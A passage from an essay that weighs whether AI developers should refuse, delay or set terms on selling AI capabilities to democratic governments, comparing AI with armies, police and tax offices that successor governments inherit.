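A refusal that only delays the capability can still be useful if an election is near. Suppose a replacement takes seven months to arrive, about as long as the Pentagon took to stop using Claude. If the election is four months away, the rival and the public will know who won before the capability arrives. The same delay achieves little if the election is three years away. It is also worth much less if the government already has a copy it can run in the meantime, as the Pentagon did.

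Better terms may do more good than either refusal or delay. If the developer can get terms that give it an 80% chance of withdrawing, selling is worth 15.5, compared with 4.0 for refusing, since a rival would then probably supply the government irrevocably. With those terms, the likelihood of being replaced is a reason to sell. But the government has to agree to them, and it has little reason to when three other companies ask for less. A law setting the same terms for every supplier would solve that problem, though the buying government would have to help pass it.

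### Armies and tax offices

The fact that an AI capability can outlast a democratic government is not enough reason to refuse to sell it to one. Armies, police forces and tax offices also outlast governments, and dictators have used all of them, but that doesn't make it wrong to train a democracy's police or sell it tanks.

The formula for irrevocable supply can favor giving a government a capability now. Suppose an army is worth 100 in each period because the country might otherwise be invaded, and does 300 of harm under a bad government. If the risk of a bad government is 15%, the expected harm is 45, well below the benefit of 100, so the country should have its army now. Denying a state capacity can also be disastrous. Besley and Persson cite an argument that France's efforts to restrict its king's revenue left it with a poor tax system, which was central to the events leading to the revolution.

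Anyone who opposes giving a democratic government AI because a worse successor could inherit it has to explain why AI would be riskier than an army, which successors also inherit. One answer is that an AI system could watch far more people than a police force can. But that distinguishes AI from police forces more than from armies. Nuclear weapons can do far more harm than any surveillance system, and democracies have handed them from one government to the next for decades.

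Reversibility only partly distinguishes AI from older state powers. A legislature can disband a regiment or stop buying ammunition, but nobody can recall a copied file. In practice, though, armies are hard to disband, especially if they resist, and the US tax service dates from the Civil War and still operates. An AI service on a developer's own servers is far easier to end than an army or a tax agency. The argument from irreversibility therefore applies to copied weights and linked records, but hardly at all to an online chatbot.

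Dependence on human cooperation is the best of the three. An army needs soldiers who will obey, and the officers in Seoul stalled instead. A tax office needs clerks, and employers who report what they pay. A system that needs very few people removes a protection that every earlier form of state power left in place to some degree.

But most of that is a forecast, since present AI systems still depend on police officers and engineers. Soldiers also obey more often than the Korean example suggests, and Myanmar's army carried out its coup without frontier AI. Tax offices have been reducing their need for cooperation for generations. Under Britain's pay-as-you-earn system, introduced in 1944, employers deduct tax before workers receive their wages, so the state no longer depends on millions of people to hand it over. On this measure, AI differs from older state capacity by degree, and the difference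 will grow only as fast as governments automate the jobs of people who could refuse.

The objection also wrongly assumes that people have been content to let armies pass freely from one government to the next. The framers of the US Constitution feared what a later ruler might do with a standing army, so they forbade Congress to fund one for more than two years at a time. The US still has a standing army, but every new Congress has to decide whether to keep funding it.
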